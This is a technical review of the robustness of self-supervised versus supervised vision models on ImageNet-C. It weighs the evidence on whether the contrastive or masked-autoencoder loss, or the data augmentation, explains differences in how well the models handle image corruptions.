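Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023), in *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, tested six self-supervised ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C, using frozen encoders and linear classifiers. SwAV and DINO had the lowest errors, followed by BYOL and Barlow Twins. SimCLR and SimSiam, a relative of BYOL without the averaged teacher, had the highest errors. At the highest corruption severity, all six performed about equally badly.

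The results table also has a supervised row, but the rows appear to be in different units. The six self-supervised methods therefore probably don't all beat supervised training, even though their "mCE" values, which range from 70.5 for SwAV to 76.0 for SimCLR, are all lower than the supervised value of 76.7.

The supervised row comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich, who divided each error by AlexNet's. The self-supervised entries can't have been divided the same way, but they make sense as plain error rates. SwAV's entry for brightness is 41. As a share of AlexNet's 56.5% error, that would mean SwAV misclassifies 23% of brightened photographs, although it misclassifies 29.5% of clean ones. The same conversion would make all six methods better on brightened images than on clean ones. Averaging SwAV's 19 columns gives 70.5%, which matches the average error listed in another table in the paper.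 The supervised mean covers the standard 15 corruption types, while the self-supervised means also include the four extra types.

Multiplying the supervised row's corruption errors by the AlexNet error rates listed in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* converts them back to raw error. For Gaussian noise, a corruption error of 80 becomes $0.80 \times 88.6\% = 70.9\%$. The next table does this for the 15 standard corruption types and averages the self-supervised rows over the same types.

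| ResNet-50 | Clean error | Average error, 15 corruptions | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (Hendrycks and Dietterich) | 23.9% | 61.0% | 49% |
| DINO | 24.7% | 74.0% | 65% |
| BYOL | 28.2% | 76.1% | 67% |
| Barlow Twins | 28.2% | 76.3% | 67% |
| SwAV | 29.5% | 72.8% | 61% |
| SimSiam | 31.7% | 78.0% | 68% |
| SimCLR | 33.1% | 78.1% | 67% |

The ranking reverses when the results are compared in the same units. Under corruption, the supervised network's error rate is 12 to 17 points lower than those of the self-supervised networks. DINO nearly matches the supervised network on clean images, but its error rate is 13 points higher on corrupted ones.

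This reversal isn't trustworthy either. Tomasev, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Self-Supervised ResNets*, measured an average error of 57% for a BYOL ResNet-50 on the same 15 corruptions, 19 points below the figure here, although their model was only 2.5 points more accurate on clean images. The mismatch is largest for fog (86% error here, 40% in theirs) and contrast (84% here, 42% in theirs). Gaps this large suggest that the two groups prepared or normalized the images differently, but neither paper contains anything that would settle it.

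The ranking among the six methods remains usable because they all went through one pipeline. SwAV made fewer errors under corruption than BYOL and Barlow Twins, despite making slightly more on clean images. However, the ranking does not separate the effect of method from that of training length, which ranged from 100 epochs for SimSiam to 800 for DINO.

### ImageNet-C by corruption type

More convincing evidence for a benefit comes from ReLIC and its successor, ReLICv2. ReLIC adds a penalty to the contrastive loss when the probabilities over the candidate partners change with the augmentation:

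$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p^{(a)} \,\|\, p^{(a')}\right)$$

Here $p^{(a)}$ and $p^{(a')}$ are the probabilities under two choices of augmentation, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero only when they are identical. The penalty therefore trains the network to keep a view's similarities to all the other images the same when, for example, its colors shift. ReLICv2 keeps this loss, uses four large and two small views of each image, and sometimes removes the background.

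With linear probes on ResNet-50, *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* reports an mCE of 87.5 for SimCLR, 72.3 for BYOL and 70.8 for the version of ReLIC that, like BYOL, uses a slowly averaged copy of the encoder. The supervised baseline is again Hendrycks and Dietterich's 76.7. BYOL beats this supervised network by 4.4 points of mCE even though its clean accuracy is almost two points lower.

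Tomasev and colleagues report accuracy instead of corruption error. After conversion, their figures for SimCLR and BYOL match the earlier ones to within a point on every corruption, so the two papers probably describe the same models and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Their supervised row is different, however. They credit it to a 2019 paper by Lim and colleagues on choosing augmentations automatically, although their like-for-like baseline elsewhere is a supervised ResNet-50 with 76.5% clean accuracy. The table shows accuracy against both supervised networks.

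| Corruption | Supervised (Hendrycks and Dietterich, converted) | Supervised (Lim and colleagues) | SimCLR | BYOL | ReLIC | ReLICv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 37.1% | 29.1% | 41.5% | 43.4% | 41.6% |
| Shot noise | 27% | 35.1% | 26.3% | 38.7% | 40.7% | 39.0% |
| Impulse noise | 23% | 30.8% | 17.3% | 31.9% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 36.8% | 22.1% | 37.8% | 40.5% | 39.7% |
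| Glass blur | 26% | 25.9% | 14.7% | 22.5% | 24.5% | 22.6% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 34.9% | 20.0% | 31.6% | 34.3% | 35.2% |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 38.1% | 18.6% | 29.6% | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Snow | 32% | 34.5% | 27.2% | 35.1% | 36.6% | 40.1% |
| Frost | 38% | 40.7% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 43.8% | 46.1% |
| Fog | 46% | 56.9% | 46.2% | 60.1% | 61.4% | 64.5% |
| Brightness | 68% | 68.1% | 59.7% | 69.0% | 69.5% | 71.0% |
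| Contrast | 39% | 40.6% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Elastic distortion | 45% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 41.5% | 42.8% | 44.6% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 32.6% | 24.2% | 46.3% | 46.8% | 46.6% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 56.0% | 43.9% | 55.9% | 57.3% | 58.4% |
| Average | 39% | 40.9% | 31.1% | 42.8% | 44.5% | 44.8% |
| Clean images | 76.1% | – | 69.3% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 77.1% |

Some apparent gains depend on which supervised network is used for comparison. On pixelation, BYOL is 14 points better than one supervised ResNet-50 but less than two points better than the other. On Gaussian noise, its lead is 4 or 12 points, depending on the network. Because two supervised ResNet-50s can differ this much, any single row is weak evidence.

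Low contrast is the clear exception. All four self-supervised encoders beat both supervised networks on it by 13 to 21 points. Even SimCLR does, which agrees with Geirhos and colleagues' findings. The training augmentations for all four include contrast changes. The self-supervised encoders do worse than both supervised networks on zoom blur, glass blur and elastic distortion, though ReLICv2 trails by a point or less on elastic distortion. Training with Gaussian blur evidently didn't protect them from blur in general.

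BYOL's lead over Lim and colleagues' network comes entirely from contrast and pixelation. On the other 13 corruptions, the two average 41.4% and 41.6%. ReLICv2's advantage is broader, since it still leads by about two points on those 13.

SimCLR is the weakest encoder in the table. Its low clean accuracy only partly explains this, because it also loses 55% of that accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 42% for BYOL and 49% for Hendrycks and Dietterich's network. SimCLR tolerated uniform noise in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, but on ImageNet-C it only matches the weaker supervised network on Gaussian noise and does worse on impulse noise.

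A later variant of BYOL, which builds an image's representation from features of local regions, shows a similar pattern. *Seeing the Whole in the Parts in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) finds that it is more robust to noise than related methods but not clearly different from them on blur.

Pretraining on more unlabeled images doesn't necessarily make a ResNet-50 more robust on ImageNet-C. Tomasev and colleagues also pretrained ReLICv2 on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million web images, for up to five times as long. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.1% to 71.4%, and accuracy on ImageNet-C fell about twice as far, from 44.8% to 33.5%. They suspect that this happened because JFT's images differ more from ImageNet's.

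### A stronger supervised baseline

Both supervised networks in the last table are fairly weak for models trained with labels. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) reports an mCE of 68.6 for its own ResNet-50 trained with labels and ordinary cross-entropy. That is better than BYOL's 72.3 and ReLIC's 70.8, and slightly better than ReLICv2's mCE of about 69.7, which is converted from its accuracies. Whether self-supervised ResNets do better on ImageNet-C therefore depends on which supervised ResNet-50 they are compared with.

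Relative mCE, which subtracts clean error, ranks the networks differently: 96.2 for the supervised cross-entropy network, 90.0 for BYOL and 88.4 for ReLIC. The supervised network makes fewer errors on corrupted images, but BYOL and ReLIC drop less from their clean accuracy. Because the clean accuracies aren't matched, the smaller drop can't be attributed to the training objective.

The same paper also reports results for a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss that uses labels, treating all images of a class as positives. Its mCE was 67.2, a small improvement on cross-entropy. Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021) also conclude, in *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, that contrastive losses make ResNets more robust to corruption than cross-entropy does. Their contrastive group includes networks trained with labels, so some of the benefit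 may come from comparing images with each other, with or without labels.

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, reached the opposite conclusion, based mainly on adversarial perturbations. Under one of their mildest attacks, which changed each pixel value by at most 0.25 on a 0–255 scale, a supervised ResNet-50 lost 50% of its clean accuracy, SimCLR 65%, SwAV 69% and BYOL 47%. SwAV's clean accuracy was within 1.4 points of the supervised network's 76.7%, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain its larger drop. However, adversarial results are only indirect evidence about robustness to noise or fog.

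### Does spreading features out help or hurt?

The two most opposed papers, by Zhong and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, blame or credit the same property. Contrastive training pushes all images apart, including images of the same class, so their features spread over the whole space. Zhong and colleagues measure this spread, called uniformity, as

$$U = -\log \mathbb{E}_{x_0,x_1}\!\left[e^{-2\lVert f(x_0) - f(x_1)\rVert^2}\right]$$

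where $f(x_0)$ and $f(x_1)$ are the normalized features of two random images. $U$ is zero if all images have the same features and grows as they move apart. In small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 ended above 2.5, and networks trained with labels ended between about 1.25 and 2.2.

To test whether spread matters, Zhong and colleagues added a small term rewarding uniformity to the loss in supervised training. Clean accuracy stayed at 94.2%. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 74.5% on darkened images and by more than four points on images with shuffled patches or pixels. Penalizing uniformity instead lowered all three. This is better evidence than a comparison of downloaded models because only one term in the loss changed. But the experiment covers one small network and one realistic corruption, darkening, where the gain was 1.6 points.

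Gupta and colleagues argue that scattering the images of one class is harmful because many of them then lie close to a boundary with another class, and a small disturbance can push them across it. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between classes was 1.98 times the distance within them for a contrastive network trained with labels, but only 1.19 times for one trained without. Their adversarial results fit this argument, because BYOL, which has no negatives to push images apart, was the only self-supervised ResNet-50 that lost no more accuracy than the supervised network. Chhipa and colleagues' ImageNet-C ranking fits less well, because SwAV, which spreads images evenly over its clusters, did better than BYOL.

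The boundary argument is most convincing for adversarial perturbations, which an attacker directs toward the nearest boundary. Fog and sensor noise aren't directed toward it, so closeness to a boundary should matter less for them. Spread could even help if it comes with the extra cues that training on labels tends to discard. None of these experiments measures the effect of boundary closeness separately from the effect of those cues on ImageNet-C.

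### What the ResNet comparisons support

Self-supervised pretraining by itself doesn't make a ResNet-50 less sensitive to common corruptions. SimCLR is usually more sensitive than a supervised network. BYOL, ReLIC and ReLICv2 do somewhat better than ordinary supervised ResNet-50s of similar clean accuracy, by roughly two to six points on ImageNet-C, but a better-trained supervised ResNet-50 does about as well as they do. The only large and repeated gain is on low contrast, and the augmentations used to train these methods include contrast changes, which may explain it. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) made the only comparison here between SimCLR and a supervised network trained with the same augmentations, and found that SimCLR's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell faster than the supervised network's.

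## Does the loss or the data augmentation produce the difference?

Contrastive training usually uses a different loss from ordinary supervised training and alters the training images much more. Supervised ResNets typically train on random crops and mirror images. *CoNe* (2023), a paper about a new loss for supervised training, also uses these by default. SimCLR and MoCo v2 add strong color changes and blur, which overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Either the loss or the augmentation could therefore explain how well a contrastive encoder does on ImageNet-C.

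Comparisons of downloaded models can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the augmentation, and researchers who train their own models don't always match the augmentations. Islam and colleagues concluded that contrastive losses make ResNets more robust, but they gave each kind of network its usual augmentations, so their cross-entropy network presumably trained on milder changes than their contrastive ones. They also trained a cross-entropy network with MoCo's augmentations, and its features transferred little better to 12 other datasets. But that test measured accuracy on new tasks, not on corrupted images.

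### Supervised networks trained with SimCLR's augmentations

SimCLR was the exception in the 2020 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, with large gains on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. To look for the cause, the same group's larger follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), compared SimCLR with ResNets trained on labels but with SimCLR's augmentations. Each SimCLR network was paired with a supervised network of the same architecture, one pair at the normal width of a ResNet-50 and the other at four times that width. The supervised networks came from Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, who had found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) that augmentation influences texture bias more than architecture or training objective does.

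The supervised networks handled the distortions about as well as SimCLR did. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the augmentations, not the self-supervised loss, made the crucial difference. In the main text they say the two kinds of network behave the same, but in the appendix they attribute SimCLR's advantage "largely" to augmentation. They plot the supervised networks' results but don't list the accuracies, so the loss could still have a small effect.

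SimCLR's overall advantage was modest. Across all 17 test sets, which include sketches and silhouettes as well as distortions, the normal-width SimCLR averaged 59.6% accuracy and an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 averaged 55.9%. SimCLR led by 3.7 points even though it is about seven points less accurate on clean ImageNet images. Without the matched supervised networks for comparison, this lead could be mistaken for a benefit of training without labels.

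MoCo v2 trains with the same kinds of augmentation as SimCLR, but it averaged only 57.1% and didn't show SimCLR's large gains on noise. The kinds of augmentation alone therefore can't explain SimCLR's results. The strength of the color changes or the length of training might matter. The control doesn't separate these possibilities, because it uses SimCLR's entire augmentation scheme.

Geirhos and colleagues also fitted a regression to the accuracies of all 52 models in their study, adding a factor only if it explained significantly more of the variation. The final regression included the size of the training set and its interaction with architecture, but not whether training was self-supervised. This is weaker evidence than the matched pairs because only eight of the 52 models were self-supervised, and all eight were contrastive ResNets.

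The matched pairs are also limited to one contrastive method and one family of convolutional networks. Geirhos and colleagues describe the comparison as one of noise generalization, and even their full set of distortions contains no weather effects or JPEG compression. The control therefore provides good evidence about SimCLR's robustness to noise, but little evidence about other methods, such as BYOL and ReLIC, or about corruptions such as fog.

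### Which changes the encoder learns to ignore

In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) kept the contrastive loss fixed and changed the augmentations. They trained three MoCo v2 ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 200 epochs: one with only crops and mirroring, one with only color changes, graying and blur, and one with all of these, the default. They then altered 1,000 validation images and measured the cosine similarity between each image's features before and after the change. A value of 1 means the change had no effect on the features.

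The last two rows of the table come from real photographs of the same scene at different exposures or with different amounts of blur.

| Change to the image | Supervised | Contrastive, crops and mirroring | Contrastive, color and blur | Contrastive, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Contrast | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Hue | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Blur | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
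| Rotation | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Exposure (real photographs) | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Blur (real photographs) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The contrastive loss doesn't by itself make an encoder tolerant of changes in contrast. When trained with only crops and mirroring, the contrastive encoder had a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.64 for the supervised network. Adding color changes and blur raised it to 0.79. If the supervised network also trained on only crops and mirroring, as is usual, switching to the contrastive loss lowered the similarity by 0.29 and the extra augmentations raised it by 0.44. This agrees with the ImageNet-C results, where the only large and repeated gain for self-supervised ResNets was on low contrast.

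On blur, however, the default contrastive network only ties with the supervised network, at 0.29, even though it trained on blurred images. By Ericsson and Gouk's second measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies, blur moved the default network's features further than the supervised network's (65.8 against 54.9). Only the network that trained without crops was tolerant of blur. Ericsson and Gouk conclude that learning to ignore changes in appearance makes an encoder more sensitive to changes in position and angle, and vice versa. An encoder trained on both kinds of change ends up in between. This may be why BYOL and similar encoders did poorly on zoom blur and glass blur despite training with Gaussian blur.

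Feature similarity helps explain which corruptions an encoder tolerates, but stable features don't guarantee accurate classification. A network with random weights scored 0.91 for similarity on the photographs with real blur, slightly higher than the default contrastive network. A collapsed encoder, which gives every image the same features, would score 1. The network trained with only color changes and blur as augmentations had the most stable features under nearly every change in appearance, but a linear classifier on those features recognized only 20% of flower images correctly, compared with 83% for the default network.

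### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

SimCLR's gain on uniform noise is harder to explain because its augmentations don't include noise. Similarity between noise and the augmentations it does use may explain the gain. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue that an augmentation can prepare a network for a nominally different corruption if the two affect images in similar ways.

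To measure this similarity, they describe each image change $t$ by how far it moves the features of a standard classifier $\hat f$ on average:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

The distance between a set of augmentations $A$ and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average shift to the nearest augmentation:

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

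The formula uses the nearest augmentation rather than the average one because a few training examples similar to a corruption are enough to make a network robust to it. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

Mintun and colleagues then trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine common augmentations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the distance $d$ and the error had a rank correlation above 0.6, so the network generally made fewer mistakes when the augmentations were closer to the corruption. Brightness was an exception, and the researchers suspect that a single, simple property like this varies too much between images for their measure to capture it.

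Some of the similarities are unexpected. Solarizing an image creates bright pixels and so resembles impulse noise. Overlaying shifted copies of an image resembles motion blur. Training with patches of Gaussian noise resembles glass blur, probably because glass blur moves pixels around at random. SimCLR's strong color changes may likewise affect a network's features in some of the same ways as noise. That would reconcile SimCLR's gain on uniform noise with the result of the matched comparison, but Mintun and colleagues studied networks trained with labels, not SimCLR.

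If augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ to test this. They wrote 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including checkerboard patterns and sparkles, while keeping the average difficulty for a normally trained network about the same as on ImageNet-C. The table gives raw error for ResNet-50s trained with labels. AutoAugment applies automatically chosen combinations of changes, Stylized-ImageNet consists of photographs redrawn in painting styles, and Patch Gaussian adds patches of noise. AugMix blends several altered copies of an image, and DeepAugment distorts an image by changing its representation inside another network.

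| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

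Every method gained less on the unfamiliar corruptions, and Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its benefit. Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness showed no such pattern. A vision transformer, for instance, had 44.5% error on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on the new test.

AugMix cut the error of a supervised ResNet-50 by 9 points, and AugMix with DeepAugment cut it by 17, although the network trained with both also had somewhat different training settings. The self-supervised encoders BYOL, ReLIC and ReLICv2 beat ordinary supervised ResNet-50s by only about two to six points, a difference that augmentation can easily produce. The results also suggest that removing the exact test corruptions from training, as the rules of ImageNet-C require, isn't enough to make a comparison fair. Mintun and colleagues recommend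 treating augmentations that resemble a test corruption with the same care as identical ones.

### Adding a self-supervised task to supervised training

Other experiments change the loss of a supervised network and leave its labels in place. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 to predict how far they had rotated each image as well as what the image showed. The two tasks share an encoder. A small extra output layer assigns probabilities to the four possible rotations, and the total loss is

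$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{4} \sum_{r \in \{0°,\,90°,\,180°,\,270°\}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{rotation}}\big(R_r(x), r\big)$$

Here $R_r(x)$ is the image $x$ rotated by $r$ degrees, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Only the first term needs a human label, $y$, because the label for the second is $r$, which the program sets when it rotates the image.

Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 94.7% to 95.5%. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, so the share of clean accuracy lost to corruption fell from 23.7% to 19.5%. The gains were largest for Gaussian noise (11.6 points) and glass blur (11.4), followed by shot noise and low contrast (8.9 each). Accuracy rose by 4.2 points on images with frost and fell slightly only on those with JPEG compression.

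To predict the rotation, the encoder has to keep information about orientation, so learning to ignore an augmentation can't explain these gains. Rotating a photograph also adds no noise, so the improvement on noise is unlikely to come from training on images that resemble the test images. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the task forces the network to learn shape. Stripes, for example, are enough to identify a zebra, but not to tell whether it is upside down.

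The experiment doesn't completely isolate the loss. The network with the extra task processes four rotated copies of every image, while the ordinary classifier processes only upright ones. The rotated copies also influence the shared encoder, so some of the benefit could come from more varied training images. A cleaner control would train the classifier on the same rotated copies without making it predict the rotation. The images are also tiny, and Geirhos and colleagues found no comparable benefit for most self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet.

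### Rewarding features that spread out

The uniformity experiment by Zhong and colleagues, in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, comes closer to changing only the loss. Uniformity, $U$, is higher when the features of different images lie further apart. Within-class variance measures the same kind of spread for a single class. For class $i$, with images $\mathcal{D}_i$, it is the average squared distance between the features of two of its images:

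$$V_i = \mathbb{E}_{x_0, x_1 \in \mathcal{D}_i} \lVert f(x_0) - f(x_1) \rVert^2$$

An encoder can raise $U$ by moving the classes apart or by spreading out the images within each class, but the first method has a limit. Suppose all the images in each of ten equally large classes had identical features, and the classes were as far apart as possible. The squared distance between any two classes would be $20/9$, and one pair of images in ten would belong to the same class, so that

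$$U = -\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{9}{10}\, e^{-2 \cdot 20/9}\right) \approx 2.2$$

Any value above this limit requires variance within the classes. MoCo v2 exceeded the limit on CIFAR-10, and its within-class variance grew during training. That variance shrank in networks trained with labels, whether they used cross-entropy or the label-based contrastive loss from *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Within-class variance therefore seems to persist because training uses no labels, rather than because the loss is contrastive.

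The table gives the full results for the supervised ResNet-18s that Zhong and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with and without the uniformity term, which had a weight of only 0.01.

| Loss | $U$ on clean images | Clean | Darkened | Pixels shuffled within patches | Patches rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.98 | 94.18% | 72.85% | 37.85% | 39.70% |
| Uniformity rewarded | 2.69 | 94.21% | 74.47% | 42.22% | 44.34% |
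| Uniformity penalized | 1.12 | 94.56% | 71.50% | 36.15% | 37.88% |

Clean accuracy can't explain the ranking, because the network that was best on clean images was the worst on all three kinds of altered image. The rewarded network's uniformity of 2.69 is above the limit of 2.2, so the term must have increased the variation within classes.

The small gain on darkened images is probably not due to chance, because repeated runs of MoCo v2 in the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points and the penalty moved accuracy in the opposite direction. But Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether the same term would help against noise, blur or compression.

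### How much is left for the loss

SimCLR's loss contributes little or nothing to its robustness advantage over supervised training. Geirhos and colleagues found that matching the augmentations removed most of that advantage. In the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction*, the supervised network even did better than SimCLR when both used the same augmentations.

The choice of loss can still affect robustness, as the gains from rotation prediction and the uniformity term suggest. The loss from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* also lowered mCE slightly. *CoNe* reports a large improvement in mCE from a loss that compares each image with its nearest neighbors. Clean accuracy was 0.6 points higher when that loss didn't also compare two augmented copies of the same image, so its benefit doesn't seem to depend on learning to ignore augmentations.

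All four of these losses use labels. Their results are evidence that a better loss can make a supervised network more robust, but they don't show what happens when the labels are removed. Adding a self-supervised task to supervised training may help even if replacing the labels with one doesn't.

The question is still open for BYOL, ReLIC and ReLICv2. Their lead over ordinary supervised ResNet-50s is small enough that either the loss or the augmentations could explain it, and ReLICv2 also removes the background from some training images, which is a further augmentation. A direct test would be to train a supervised ResNet-50 on the same views and compare it with the self-supervised models on ImageNet-C at matched clean accuracy. Without that test, augmentation is the more likely explanation for most of the lead, because it has produced much larger gains on the same benchmark without a change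 of loss.

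## How do masked autoencoders compare after fine-tuning?

MAE's pretraining normally augments images only by cropping and mirroring them, so any robustness an encoder gains from it can't come from training on blurred or recolored images. However, the main ImageNet-C results for MAE come from encoders that researchers then fine-tuned with labels, and fine-tuning adds strong augmentations of its own. In effect, these results compare a classifier trained only with labels to one trained first to fill in missing patches and then with labels.

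### MAE overtakes supervised training as the encoder grows

Kaiming He and colleagues pretrained encoders of three sizes for 1,600 epochs, fine-tuned them on clean ImageNet photographs and tested them on ImageNet-C. They also trained the same three architectures from scratch with labels. The largest, ViT-Huge, has 632 million weights and uses 14-pixel patches. The table's last column is a rough conversion from mCE, using AlexNet's average error.

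| Encoder | Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Labels only | 82.3% | 45.8 | 22% |
| ViT-Base | MAE, then labels | 83.6% | 51.7 | 29% |
| ViT-Large | Labels only | 82.6% | 42.3 | 19% |
| ViT-Large | MAE, then labels | 85.9% | 41.8 | 22% |
| ViT-Huge | Labels only | 83.1% | 41.3 | 19% |
| ViT-Huge | MAE, then labels | 86.9% | 33.8 | 16% |
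| ViT-Huge, 448 × 448 pixels | MAE, then labels | 87.8% | 36.8 | 19% |

Measured by mCE, MAE is clearly worse than supervised training at the Base size, about equal at Large and clearly better at Huge. But MAE has higher clean accuracy at every size, so being equal at Large means it loses more accuracy to corruption there, where its lead falls from 3.3 points on clean images to almost nothing on corrupted ones. Only the MAE ViT-Huge loses a smaller share of its accuracy than its supervised counterpart. Its lead grows from nearly 4 points on clean images to about 6 on corrupted ones.

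In the last row, raising the resolution improved the MAE ViT-Huge's clean accuracy by 0.9 points but worsened its mCE by 3.0, so robustness can't be safely inferred from clean accuracy. The published ImageNet-C files are 224 × 224 pixels. If He and colleagues enlarged them, a network fine-tuned on sharp 448-pixel photographs would have received images that were slightly blurry as well as corrupted. This explanation is a guess, and DINOv2's better score at 448 pixels doesn't fit it well.

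### What could explain the reversal

Part of the explanation is that supervised accuracy improves little as the networks get larger. From ViT-Base to ViT-Huge, the supervised networks gained only 0.8 points of clean accuracy, while the MAE networks gained 3.3. He et al. saw signs of overfitting in the larger supervised networks and had to average the weights over the course of training to limit it. Without this averaging, ViT-Huge reached 80.9%, less than ViT-Large's 81.5%. ImageNet probably has too few labeled photographs for a network of this size, so MAE's advantage at the Huge size is partly due to a weak supervised baseline.

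A supervised model trained on more labeled images would be a stronger baseline, but the available comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The MAE ViT-Large is slightly more accurate than Paul and Chen's supervised ViT-Large, whose labeled training data also included the larger version of ImageNet, and its mCE is 3.7 points lower. But He and colleagues' supervised ViT-Large also has a lower mCE than Paul and Chen's, despite being 2.6 points less accurate on clean images. The training recipe could therefore account for most of the 3.7-point gap.

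He and colleagues used fairly similar recipes for fine-tuning and supervised training. Both included RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotation or altered contrast, mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. But the supervised ViT-Base trained this way for 300 epochs and the MAE ViT-Base for only 100, which could explain why MAE does worse at the Base size. The difference in epochs can't explain why MAE does better with the larger encoders, because the ratio is even greater for them (200 epochs against 50).

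Fine-tuning also changes the early layers less in a larger encoder. He and colleagues set each transformer block's learning rate to 0.75 times that of the block after it. The first block's rate is therefore about 4% of the last block's in ViT-Base, which has 12 blocks, and about 0.1% in ViT-Large, which has 24. The early layers of a large MAE encoder stay close to their pretrained weights as a result, so pretraining may have more influence on how the fine-tuned classifier handles corrupted images. The results don't show whether that helps, because He and colleagues didn't vary this setting separately for ImageNet-C.

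Capacity might matter too, since predicting exact pixels may take up capacity that a small MAE encoder needs for recognizing objects. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) report a result in *PR-MIM* that fits this idea. They pretrained two ViT-Base encoders for 800 epochs each, one with MAE and one with MFF, a variant that also feeds features from earlier layers into the reconstruction. The last layers of an MFF encoder should therefore have less pixel detail to carry. After fine-tuning, the MFF encoder had an mCE of 49.0 and the MAE encoder had 51.2.

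Simply predicting fewer pixels doesn't have the same effect. When Li and colleagues had the decoder ignore hidden patches making up half of the image, mCE rose slightly, to 51.9 for MAE and 50.5 for MFF. Their method, which restores the missing targets with little computation, brought the two back to 51.4 and 49.9.

### DINO and MoCo v3 at nearly the same clean accuracy

*MultiMAE* has the most useful comparison between pretraining objectives, because the clean accuracies are close and every model is a ViT-Base. It uses the official DINO and MoCo v3 encoders and a new MAE encoder pretrained for 1,600 epochs. All the self-supervised encoders were pretrained on ImageNet and then had the same 100 epochs of fine-tuning. The supervised model is the official DeiT.

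| ViT-Base | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (DeiT) | 81.8% | 49.7 |
| DINO | 83.1% | 45.5 |
| MoCo v3 | 82.8% | 46.2 |
| MAE | 83.3% | 51.6 |
| MultiMAE | 83.3% | 49.1 |

DINO and MAE differ by 0.2 points of accuracy on clean images but by 6.1 points of mCE, or roughly 5 points of accuracy on corrupted images. Clean accuracy, network size, pretraining images and fine-tuning can't explain a gap this large. MoCo v3 is nearly as robust as DINO, even though only MoCo v3 uses negative examples, so they don't seem to matter much here.

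The gap may come from augmentation rather than from any advantage of matching views over predicting pixels, because DINO and MoCo v3 trained on views with altered colors and blur, and MAE trained on neither. He and colleagues trained an MAE variant with color changes but didn't report its results on ImageNet-C. Testing it there would be a simple way to see how much of DINO's lead comes from augmentation.

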